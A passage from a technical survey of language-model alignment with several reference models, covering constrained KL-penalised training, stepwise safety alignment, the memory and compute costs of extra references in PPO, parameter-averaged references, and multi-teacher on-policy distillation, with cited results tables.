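Stored samples can only represent policies that are fairly close to the one that produced them. With one reference and n responses per prompt, the estimated KL cannot exceed log n, which is 4.85 nats for 128 responses. A budget of 10 nats would therefore always appear satisfied, and the estimated multiplier would fall to zero.

A small sample causes the opposite error with safety constraints. Reweighting cannot produce anything safer than the safest response in the sample, so the estimate understates how much safety a given multiplier achieves. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues found that the multiplier was too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict constraints. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins.

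Several references make the problem much worse. If the stored responses come from π_1, each one needs the importance weight

Π_k [π_k(y)/π_1(y)]^(λ_k/Λ) exp(r(y)/Λ).

Suppose the gap between two references' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 50 nats across responses, as in the earlier example. With equal multipliers, the log importance weight then has a standard deviation of 25 nats before the reward has any effect. If the log weights are roughly normally distributed, the largest of 128 weights is typically several hundred times the second largest, so a single response per prompt determines the estimate.

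If the developer draws responses from all the references, sampling each in proportion to its weight, the references' part of the importance weight is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. In the earlier example of 100 independent choices, this reduces the number of samples needed from about 10^27 to about 10^13, which is still far too many.

The formula also assumes that the policy can be any distribution. If the network does not reach the predicted optimum, the calculated multipliers may be wrong for the policy it learned, and the second stage does not correct them. Primal-dual training can adjust the multipliers because it measures the current policy throughout. A developer using the two-stage method can check the trained model, tighten the threshold and train again, but this reintroduces repeated training runs.

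### Learning from preferences alone

DPO-style methods for constrained alignment face a different obstacle. Labellers compare responses for helpfulness and for safety separately, so no dataset records preferences for the combined reward r + λg. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem by training for one quality at a time. If π_r is the optimal policy for helpfulness alone, the constrained optimum is

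π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r + λg)/β) ∝ π_r(y|x) exp(λg/β).

The developer therefore trains for helpfulness first, then uses the resulting model as the reference for a second run on safety data. The second run replaces β with β/λ (0.025 if β = 0.1 and λ = 4). The method relies on reverse KL, for which the exponentials of the two scores multiply. In theory, the order of the two runs makes no difference.

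Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, start instead from the model of how labellers judge cost, where cost c is the negative of the safety score. They rearrange the formula for the optimum to express c in terms of the reward and the policy, and then replace the reward with the log-probabilities of a policy already trained for helpfulness. The original reference cancels, leaving for each cost comparison

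−log σ( (β/λ) log[π(y_s)/π_r(y_s)] − (β/λ) log[π(y_c)/π_r(y_c)] ),

where y_s is the safer response and y_c the costlier one. This is exactly the DPO loss in the second step of stepwise alignment. The two methods differ in how they choose λ.

Wachi's team considers updating λ during training too slow and unstable, so they try several values instead. They also propose a search that needs less computation, in which they train one policy with a deliberately large λ and average its parameters with those of π_r. This should work because the geometric mean of the two policies, with a weight of q on the safer one, is exactly the optimum for q times that large λ. Averaging the parameters only approximates this mean, but it requires no further training.

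Wei's team still alternates between training a policy with the current λ and adjusting λ. They base each adjustment on the policy's average cost, which they estimate by reweighting a fixed set of labelled responses from the reference model. Their practical version starts from a policy trained with λ = 2 and uses 1,024 labelled examples. They report that less than an hour of extra training gave better results than keeping λ fixed.

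In Wachi's experiments with Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 rated several stepwise models above Safe RLHF for both helpfulness and safety, using 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. Training for safety before helpfulness usually gave similar results to the opposite order, but with β/λ = 0.01 it led to a noticeably different balance between the two. The team suggests that the network's limits or imperfect optimisation may explain this gap between theory and practice.

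*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO; Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses preference probabilities instead of rewards. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison policy's on the main quality, while keeping the same probability for each other quality above a set threshold. For given multipliers, a formula gives the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference, and the model learns to imitate responses from the dataset, each weighted by this ratio. To allow for estimation error, the method requires the estimate of each constrained probability to meet its threshold even under the least favourable reweighting of the data within a small KL limit.

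The practical algorithm updates the multipliers and the policy together. At regular intervals, it replaces the reference with a recent policy and resets each threshold to a fraction of what that policy achieved. The thresholds are therefore no longer fixed requirements, such as a minimum for a protected group.

The team tested MOPO on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using separate reward models to score three qualities. Rewards-in-Context, which includes reward scores in the model's input, was the strongest of the four multi-objective baselines in this test.

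| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

MOPO clearly did better on the first two qualities but slightly worse on harmlessness, so it did not beat this baseline on every measure.

### What the guarantees cover

Latham and Moharrami give the most detailed analysis of minimising the dual function with a fixed set of preference data. They fit both rewards to the comparisons and then adjust a single multiplier, computing the exact optimal policy at every step. Their guarantee accounts for the limited data and the limited number of steps. The table compares this guarantee with those for the other methods.

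| Method | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The true optimum also meets the constraints according to the estimated scores | Losses in proportion to the errors in the scores |
| Latham and Moharrami | A finite list of responses, rewards linear in known features, exact averages | The final policy |
| Wei and colleagues | Bounded rewards and costs, a known upper limit for the multiplier | A random mixture of all the policies trained |
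| Wachi and colleagues | Rewards linear in known features | The final policy, with a loss that depends on the error in λ |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Correctly chosen thresholds | The ideal problem, not the practical algorithm |

Some of these guarantees are too weak to be useful at realistic settings. Wachi's bounds contain the factor exp(2B|λ* − λ|/β), where B limits the size of the rewards and λ* is the correct multiplier. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier makes this factor 7.4, and an error of 0.5 makes it about 22,000.

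In Wei's analysis, one error term shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of training rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Another depends on the largest ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's. If β = 0.1 and the other constants are 1, the general upper bound on this ratio is e^60, or about 10^26.

Errors in the scores also matter more as the policy moves away from the reference. Huang and colleagues bound the additional shortfall in true safety by

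ε(1 + √S)/√2,

where ε measures the safety model's error in comparing two responses from the reference, and S is the average of [π(y)/π_ref(y)]² over the reference's responses. If the trained policy gives only responses that make up 1% of the reference's output, S is at least 100 and the bound is at least 7.8ε. Wei's team also objects that it is hard to verify whether the true optimum meets the constraints according to the estimated scores.

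Latham and Moharrami offer a stricter alternative for a single constraint. They raise the threshold by the estimated error in the constrained reward, then find the multiplier by bisection, which halves the range of possible values at each step and narrows it by a factor of about a million in twenty steps. If some policy can meet the raised threshold, the resulting policy meets the original threshold with high probability. This method does not extend directly to several constraints, because there is no longer a single range to halve.

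The experiment tested a simpler version in which the policy chose between only two stored responses to each prompt, so every average could be computed exactly. It used about 74,000 training comparisons. The table shows the average scores from the fitted rewards, with a minimum of −0.647 for helpfulness.

| | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, training data | −1.900 | −0.887 |
| Learned policy, training data | −1.603 | −0.648 |
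| Learned policy, test data | −1.604 | −0.629 |

The policy came within 0.001 of the minimum on the training data and exceeded it on the test data, while safety also improved. However, the researchers chose the step sizes by a rule of thumb and used the average multiplier over the run, so their theorem does not cover this result. They also did not train a language model to reproduce the policy. They say that, for open-ended text, it is a substantial assumption that the optimal policy can be calculated exactly.

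## Memory, computation and repeated runs

Le and colleagues called direct RL with several KL constraints slow and unstable. Their published running times come from the first version of their paper, which had no RL baseline. Five runs took 4 to 6 hours on the small datasets, and three runs took two to three days on the large ones. Without a timed comparison, the best way to check whether direct RL is slow is to count the models, operations and training runs that the extra references require.

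### What PPO keeps in memory

*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists four models in a standard PPO pipeline: the policy, a value model that predicts the reward from each point in a response, a reward model and a reference model. PPO trains the policy and the value model and keeps the other two frozen.

Suppose each model has 7 billion parameters. A frozen model stored at 16-bit precision needs 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB. A model being trained needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 112 GB. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the optimiser takes 12 because it stores a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages.

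A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on the token takes about 6N, because the backward pass needs twice as many operations as the forward pass.

| Model | State | Memory | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 112 GB | 2N to generate, 6N to train |
| Value model | Trained | 112 GB | 2N to predict, 6N to train |
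| Reward model | Frozen | 14 GB | 2N |
| Each reference | Frozen | 14 GB | 2N |

With one reference, training takes 252 GB of memory and 20N operations per token. With three, it takes 280 GB and 24N, which is 11% more memory and 20% more operations. If PPO trains on each batch four times, as it often does, the increase in operations falls to 7%, because the references score each response only once.

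These totals leave out working memory, which can be large. Even a small increase matters to a developer whose memory is already full. *Aryabhata 2*, a 2026 report on a model for science and mathematics problems, describes removing the KL term because the policy and a single reference model together exceeded the memory of two H100 GPUs.

A frozen model does not have to stay on the GPU, however. At a transfer rate of 25 GB per second, loading a 14 GB reference takes about 0.6 seconds, so a developer can run three references in turn using the GPU memory of one. The scores take almost no memory, since the k1 penalty needs only one log-probability per sampled token. Comparing complete next-token distributions takes far more. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each model's output fills 300 MB. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids nearly all of this memory use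 by keeping the 100 most likely tokens and a single term for the rest.

### How much longer each step takes

Generation takes longer than operation counts suggest, because the policy produces a response one token at a time and reads all its weights from memory for each token. A reference model, by contrast, processes the finished text in a single parallel pass.

In synchronous training, the update also cannot start until the slowest response is finished. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The longest responses were 25 to 32 times the median length, and generation took 66% to 72% of the time in each step. Reward scoring and reference passes together typically took less than 15%.

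The share of each training step spent generating responses depends heavily on response length. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model writing responses of the lengths seen in a commercial service, and 58% when they lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports over 95% with response limits of 32,000 tokens or more. Extra reference models therefore take up a larger share of the step in ordinary preference training, where responses are fairly short, than in training for long reasoning.

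Two sources allow a rough estimate of that share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives approximate timings for PPO with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. *ReDiPPO* (2026) times a forward pass through a model the same size as its policy. The method uses no KL penalty, so this timing is only a stand-in for that of a reference model, but the computation is similar.

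| Workload | Whole step | One forward pass | Increase from two more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, 512-token responses | 50–75 s | 4–6 s | 16% |
| ReDiPPO, shorter responses | 1,840 s | 77 s | 8% |
| ReDiPPO, long reasoning | 9,629 s | 323 s | 7% |

Going from one reference to three would thus make a step perhaps 7% to 16% longer if the passes run one after another. *HetRL* (2025) instead treats the reward, reference and value passes as parallel tasks, so references on separate GPUs need not delay the update, though they still occupy hardware. Gao's team also describes systems that score finished responses while the GPUs are still generating the long ones. They found that this saves little time with one reference, because scoring is already short, but leaves plenty of idle time for running a second or third.

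All of this assumes that the references are no larger than the policy. Wu and Echarghaoui used seven references with about 44 billion parameters in total, and a policy with 0.5 billion. Running all seven on one token takes 88 billion operations, while training the policy on it takes 3 billion. In RL, references like these would account for most of the compute used in scoring and training.

### Storing the references' scores

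Wu and Echarghaoui could practically use seven references because they used DPO-style losses. The preference pairs and the references never change, so each reference has to score each response only once. The researchers computed these scores in advance and trained without loading the references. For one split of 7,000 pairs, seven references produce 98,000 scores, which fit in less than half a megabyte.

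They also had practical reasons, since the standard DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used library, did not support several references, and running all seven repeatedly would have exceeded their computing budget. Le's team also used stored scores and reports that MRPO adds minimal computation to DPO. Stored scores remain valid when the weights α_k change, so a developer can try new weights without running the references again.

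In RL, the references cannot score all the responses in advance, because the policy keeps generating new ones. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses per step and 500 tokens per response produces 256 million tokens. Scoring them with one 7-billion-parameter reference requires about 3.6 × 10^18 operations, which takes 2.5 hours on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Training the policy once on the same tokens takes 7.5 hours, before counting generation. DPO largely avoids the reference computation, which is substantial but not the main reason RL needs more compute.

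### Matching different tokenisers

References from other model families add engineering work. These models split text differently from the policy and have different vocabularies, as *SimCT* (2026) points out. The policy's token IDs don't match the reference's, so the software has to decode each response into text, put the prompt into the format the reference expects, and retokenise both with the reference's tokeniser.

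That is enough for a single penalty at the end of the response. To spread the penalty over the text, the software also has to find the token boundaries that both models share, as *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. If the policy splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the reference splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", the only shared boundaries are at the start and end of the word, so the whole word becomes one group with one total log-probability from each model.

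*SimpleOPD* (2026) more simply matches only tokens that cover exactly the same text. For all other tokens, it substitutes the trained model's own log-probability for the teacher's. In a KL penalty, this would make the difference zero at every unmatched token, so the policy could drift from the reference there without penalty. Grouping the tokens avoids this problem because it preserves the total difference.

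### The cost of choosing the settings

With several references, developers usually train more than once to choose β and the weights, or a KL budget for each reference. The table shows the number of combinations in a full search over either weights in steps of 0.1 and five values of β, or five budgets per reference.

| References | Sets of weights | With five values of β | Five budgets per reference |
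|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 55 | 25 |
| 3 | 66 | 330 | 125 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,430 | 625 |
| 7 | 8,008 | 40,040 | 78,125 |

The larger searches are impractical, and Le's team tried only three fixed weights. Results also vary between random seeds, so a developer may need several runs per setting to tell whether a weight is better or the run was lucky.

Even a small search over the weights adds far more running time than the extra references do. If two more references make each step 16% longer, one run takes 1.16 times as long as a run with a single reference, and ten runs to choose the weights take 11.6 times as long. Some of this increase would occur with a single reference too, since β also requires a search, but each additional reference adds another setting to choose.

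Learned multipliers can replace the search for weights, but Moskovitz's team still needed ten preliminary runs to find the thresholds. Computing the multipliers from stored responses also avoids repeated training, unless the reference models disagree so much that the estimates become unreliable.

When preferences change, the new weights or budgets define a different optimal policy, so a developer who wants to serve 20 groups, each with a different balance of preferences, may need 20 training runs. Starting each run from an earlier policy can shorten it, but in RL the new policy still has to generate fresh responses and every reference model still has to score them.

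### Adapters and removing the value model

The largest memory savings come from the trained models, because LoRA lets developers train only a set of added parameters, called an adapter. Le's team attached adapters to two matrices in each layer, which gives Llama-2-7b about 4.2 million trainable parameters. These need less than 0.1 GB, including gradients and optimiser state.

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) introduces Hydra-PPO, which keeps one full network in memory instead of PPO's usual four and attaches separate adapters for the policy and the value model. For 7-billion-parameter models, this reduces the frozen weights from 56 GB to 14 GB. Sharing one adapter between the policy and the value model saved slightly more memory but worked worse.

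Several references can also share the network if each is an adapter on the same base model. A reference from another family needs its own 14 GB, so adding two such references to a 14 GB adapter setup triples the memory for weights to 42 GB. But references that share the network are the least likely to add much, since Le's team found larger gains from pairing models from different families. Adapters do not reduce the computation needed for scoring, because each reference pass still runs through the whole network.

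Another option is to remove the value model, as GRPO does. In the 7-billion-parameter example, this lowers the total from 252 GB to 140 GB. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly estimates that removing the value model frees close to half the memory.

The saving can require more samples. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compares PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better with small batches. GRPO matched or beat the tested versions of PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 responses in mathematics, and matched them at about 2,000 for agents working in a computer terminal. Once it had caught up, GRPO needed less estimated computation. None of these runs used several reference models, each of which would have to score every response in the larger batches.

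### Averaging the references into one model

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the memory and computation that extra references require by averaging their parameters. It fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds, averages the two networks, and uses the result as the only reference for PPO. The policy starts as one of the two fine-tuned models. PPO holds one reference and runs one reference pass however many models are averaged, but each model must still be trained first.

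The team tested this on three models and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the responses. The table shows SALSA's win rate against ordinary PPO, counting a tie as half a win.

| Test prompts | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 52.5% | 51.9% | 57.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.8% | 52.4% | 50.7% |

SALSA won more judgements than it lost in all nine comparisons, but most judgements were ties, and in four of the nine the gap between wins and losses could easily be due to chance. The results on Arena-Hard are the most consistent. With Llama2-7B, for example, SALSA won 102 judgements on Arena-Hard, lost 62 and tied 335. In a further test, averaging three models worked better than averaging two.

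Chegini's team also compared PPO with two KL terms against PPO with one, which Le's experiment did not do. Using Mistral-7B, they penalised the average of the KL divergences from the two fine-tuned models, which is the multi-reference objective with equal weights. This version scored 48.4% and 47.2% against ordinary PPO on two sets of prompts, slightly worse but by a margin that could be due to chance. The team mentions tuning the KL coefficient for PPO and SALSA but not for this version. The two references differed only in their random seeds, so the test is weak evidence about references that disagree strongly. It does suggest that adding a second KL term doesn't necessarily ruin a PPO run or improve it.

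In theory, the two approaches should be similar. When two networks differ only slightly, averaging their parameters roughly averages their log-probabilities for each next token, which approximates a geometric mean. SALSA's advantage may come instead from the quality of the averaged model. Before any RL, the averaged model had a higher reward than either of the two original models. Replacing it with the second model alone lowered the win rate against PPO to 43%.

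SALSA also worked best with a weaker penalty, a β of 0.01 compared with 0.2 for ordinary PPO. At 0.01, ordinary PPO produced gibberish. With a high β, SALSA's responses shrank towards nothing. The policy starts some distance from the averaged reference, and an empty response has no KL penalty, so writing less is an easy way to reduce the penalty. The same incentive exists with several separate references.

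Averaging also leaves settings to tune. Chegini's team retuned β for each mixing weight they tried, and equal weights worked best. They left unequal weights for larger sets of models, and the use of averaged references in DPO, to future work.

The method works only for networks with the same architecture, and it relies on them having started from the same pretrained model. It could not combine Llama with Mistral, or the seven references in Wu and Echarghaoui's study. Averaging the references also leaves only one KL divergence to measure, so no reference can have its own budget or multiplier.

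## Giving each prompt its own reference: multi-teacher distillation

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses several reference models but computes only one KL term per response, because it chooses the reference according to the prompt. For example, a model trained on mathematics serves as the reference for mathematics questions, and a model trained on code serves as the reference for programming tasks. Researchers call these references teachers and the policy the student, because the policy learns to match whichever reference is assigned to the prompt. Xiaomi used this method to train a 309-billion-parameter model, the strongest counterexample to the view that RL with several references is impractical.

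### From specialists to one model

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the pipeline, which Xiaomi developed with Peking University. It has three stages.

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. Starting from this checkpoint, they train one specialist per domain with RL. Each run has its own reward, such as a program that checks mathematical answers or runs software tests, and the runs can take place at the same time.
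3. They freeze the specialists and train another copy of the stage-one checkpoint to match them.

In the third stage, the student generates a response to each prompt, and a domain label selects the teacher. The teacher computes its own probability for each token in the response. Training minimises the reverse KL from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's, averaged over the tokens in the response. This stage uses no reward model or answer checker, so rewards influence the student only through the teachers' earlier training.

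Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher generated, so the student isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. Here, the student trains on its own responses, including any mistakes in them.

### The signal at each token

For a sampled token y_t, the advantage is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t).

If the student gives the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is −1.61, and the update makes the token less likely. Ma's team clips the advantage to between −5 and 5, which takes effect when one model gives the token more than about 148 times the other's probability. Existing PPO or GRPO software needs no other change, and the method needs no value model.

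This advantage is the k1 penalty with no other reward, except that each token's update ignores how that token affects later disagreement. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring this effect biases the gradient estimate for the KL between whole responses but makes it much less noisy. The paper's upper bound on the variance grows with the square of the response length instead of its fourth power, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 16. The bias matters less with one teacher per prompt, because a student that copies the teacher exactly minimises both the whole-response KL and the token-level version.

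A second version of the loss compares probabilities for the teacher's k most likely tokens, not just the sampled one. Ma's team used k = 64. With p for the student's probability and q for the teacher's, the loss at each position is

Σ_v [p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) − p(v) + q(v)].

Without the last two terms, each token's contribution to the truncated sum is lowest at p = q/e, or 37% of the teacher's probability. The student could therefore reduce its loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list, where nothing penalises it. With them, the slope with respect to p is log(p/q), which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, and each token's contribution is the k3 estimator multiplied by p.

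### Results at Xiaomi

Ma and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement a single model retained. A score of 0 means the model performs the same as the stage-one checkpoint, and 1 means it performs the same as the specialist.

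| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |
| RL on one domain after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Joint RL on all domains | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
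| Multi-teacher distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |

Plain averaging does badly partly because it reduces each specialist's changes to a third of their size. Task arithmetic adds the specialists' changes to the shared checkpoint instead, and does much better with almost no computation.

Distillation's lead over joint RL looks larger in normalised scores than in raw accuracy, where it is 0.2 percentage points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software benchmark has 500 tasks and the team ran each once, so 1.6 points is eight tasks. The experiment is better evidence that distillation can match joint RL than that it beats it.

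Distillation approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 training samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But the specialists had already trained on about 500,000 responses in total. Distillation therefore saves training only for a developer who already has the specialists, or who expects to restart one domain's training without repeating the others.

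Xiaomi then used the full pipeline for MiMo-V2-Flash, its 309-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT25, mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench, instruction following | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
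| τ²-Bench, tool use | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Telecom, tool use | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

The student matched or beat its teachers on five of the seven benchmarks. The team did not run joint RL at this scale, so the results show that the method works on a large model but not that it was the best choice.

The teachers added almost no measurable time. Each runs as a separate service, and the training software sends each response to its teacher as soon as the student finishes it, while the student is still generating others. Each response needs a pass through only one teacher, however many there are. The developer still has to provide hardware for all of them.

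The pipeline can also run more than once. When Ma's team trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student and then distilled those specialists, the normalised score rose from 0.937 to 0.986.

### Why the teachers' origin matters

All the teachers in these experiments started from the same checkpoint as the student. To test whether this mattered, the team replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, and kept the other two teachers. The student's average accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks was 50.0% before distillation.

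| Mathematics teacher | Loss | Mathematics accuracy | Normalised score, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist from the same checkpoint | Sampled token | 58.4% | 0.937 |
| Specialist from the same checkpoint | Top 64 tokens | 58.3% | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sampled token | 48.6% | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Top 64 tokens | 0.7% | −1.190 |

The stronger outside teacher made the student worse at mathematics. With the top-64 loss, training collapsed around step 18, though the student's software engineering score was unaffected. The initial KL was about 0.19 nats per token with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the specialist, or about 190 and 40 nats over 1,000 tokens.

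Le and colleagues found the opposite for MRPO, which gained most from a reference of a different family once they clipped that reference's scores. However, preference data determine the direction of training in MRPO, whereas the teacher alone determines it in distillation.

Other experiments support choosing closely related teachers. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO produced a better student than a stronger 4-billion-parameter one. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes its success with four domains to the student already being close to its teachers.

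A shared origin is not enough, however. Fu and colleagues used a teacher that other developers had fine-tuned from the student's own starting model, and the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 28.2% to 36.4%, far below the teacher's 56.0%. How far the teacher has moved from that starting model seems to matter. A teacher can also be too close to the student. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the ten most likely next tokens the student and teacher had in common. On science and tool-use tasks, larger teachers with an overlap of 55% to 65% helped little, and teachers with an overlap above 85% had almost nothing left to teach. The RL-trained teachers in that study were all above 85%, which is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's results and suggests that the best distance depends on the task.

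### Why this is easier than several penalties at once

Routing is equivalent to the multi-reference objective with the reward removed and α_k set to 1 for the teacher assigned to each prompt and 0 for the rest. This avoids most of the difficulties described in the earlier sections.

With one teacher, the lowest possible KL is zero, and the student reaches it by copying the teacher, so the advantages shrink as training succeeds. Distillation also has no reward for the KL term to outweigh. With two references that disagree about a prompt, the penalties keep varying from one response to the next even at the optimum.

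The student gets a signal at every token, whereas in ordinary RL a single score may cover thousands of tokens. The method also doesn't need multipliers, so there are none to oscillate against the policy. The developer still has to choose how many prompts come from each domain, and *Nash-MOPD* (2026) treats that mixture as the way to trade one domain against another.

Without a reward, the loss doesn't train the student to do better than its teachers. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward back and keeps the KL penalty towards the teacher, which makes it ordinary RLHF with the teacher as the reference.

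### Failure modes and their fixes

Fu's team studied what goes wrong when training uses only the sampled token. They found three problems.

| Problem | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Most sampled tokens have a negative advantage | A few positive tokens, often fillers, dominate training | Compare the teacher's most likely tokens at each position |
| The student writes text the teacher would rarely produce | The teacher may give high probability to each token of a repetitive loop | Exclude very unlikely tokens when the student generates responses |
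| The models split text or formatting markers differently | The teacher penalises text it agrees with | Leave the affected markers out of the loss |

The first fix rescales both models' probabilities to sum to one within the teacher's list, as an alternative to Xiaomi's correction term. Training quickly collapsed without this rescaling. The average mathematics score rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. A second experiment alternated between mathematics and a text-based household task, with a different teacher for each. The mathematics average rose from 34.8% to 41.7%, and success on the household task rose from 90.6% to 95.3%.

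The fixes depend on each other. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the sampled-token method scored 20.4%. Comparing the teacher's top tokens lowered this to 17.7%, but adding the restriction on unlikely tokens raised it to 23.6%.

Even a well-measured signal can mislead the student, because a teacher's preference for a token does not mean the token leads to a better answer. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) took 512 responses from a small student and found the point in each where the student disagreed most with a larger teacher. It substituted the teacher's preferred token there and had the student finish the response. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

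The student also has to be good enough to write responses worth correcting. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, combined four specialists, including one for telecom support. They measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model would succeed in all four attempts at a telecom task. The specialist scored 67.8%, but the student reached only 58.3% with on-policy distillation alone. Fine-tuning the student on the specialists' responses before on-policy distillation raised its score to 69.4%.

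### Replications in late 2026

The method spread quickly after Xiaomi's paper appeared in June 2026. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that combines seven specialists, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) uses four teachers for a model small enough to run on a phone. Few of these reports compare distillation with an alternative, but three studies give more evidence about its reliability.

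In *M3OPD-Reasoner*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on image and video reasoning with three teachers. Across 21 benchmarks, the original model averaged 69.4%. The teachers averaged 75.2% on their own domains, and the distilled student had the same average. Joint RL from the same starting model reached 74.4%, or 86% of the teachers' gain, close to the 88% in Xiaomi's experiment. Applying joint RL to the distilled student raised its average to 75.9%, so the two methods can also work in sequence.

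*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, reports that a 20-billion-parameter student retained an average of 99.9% of its teachers' gains across four domains, ranging from 90% in instruction following to 114% in tool use. It does not compare the student with joint RL. XPeng's developers found that the losses differed in scale between teachers, so they divided each teacher's losses by their standard deviation and capped the result at 5. This raised the score from 0.972 to 0.996 in a matched test. However, a cap of 10 scored 0.883, lower than both a cap of 5 and no cap. An intermediate setting has no obvious reason to do worst, so differences of this size may be partly noise. Xiaomi's lead of 0.055 over joint RL may be partly noise too.

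The main evidence against the method comes from *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following. Plain multi-teacher distillation retained only 35.6% of the specialists' gain, compared with 49.3% for joint RL and 71.7% for task arithmetic.

Disagreement between the teachers did not appear to be the main cause. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers were so short that they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss. The student also approached some teachers faster than others. In addition, the team reused each batch for several updates without recalculating the student's probabilities, so the advantages went out of date. The team then rebalanced the tokens, gave more weight to domains where the student was still far from its teacher, and refreshed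 the student's probabilities before each update. These changes raised the figure to 83.4%.

Xiaomi's loss averages over each response first, so short and long answers count equally, which may explain why its experiment did not have the same imbalance. But length alone cannot account for the difference, because XPeng's developers averaged over all tokens and even gave instruction following a lower weight, and their student still retained 90% of the instruction-following teacher's gain.

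### When people disagree about the same prompt

Routing avoids conflicts between teachers by using one teacher for each prompt, which works because a mathematics question has an obvious teacher. If two groups want different answers to the same question, the topic doesn't determine which group's teacher to use, so routing does not resolve the conflict.

If a developer trains a teacher for each of two groups and picks one at random for every response, the student minimises the average of the two reverse KL terms. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that this leads to the normalised geometric mean of the teachers, the same combined reference as in the multi-reference objective. If one teacher gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the student settles at 50% each. Each token's advantage is then still 0.59 or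 −1.61, depending on which teacher was picked, so the updates remain noisy however long training lasts.

The geometric mean is attractive here because a teacher that gives the options similar probabilities dilutes another teacher's strong preference less than it would under the arithmetic mean, as in the earlier example of a dangerous token. But Di and colleagues find that reverse KL is sensitive to any teacher that gives a good response a very low probability, which is the veto described earlier. They add that, over long responses, reverse KL can favour an incorrect beginning because of how the teachers would continue from it.

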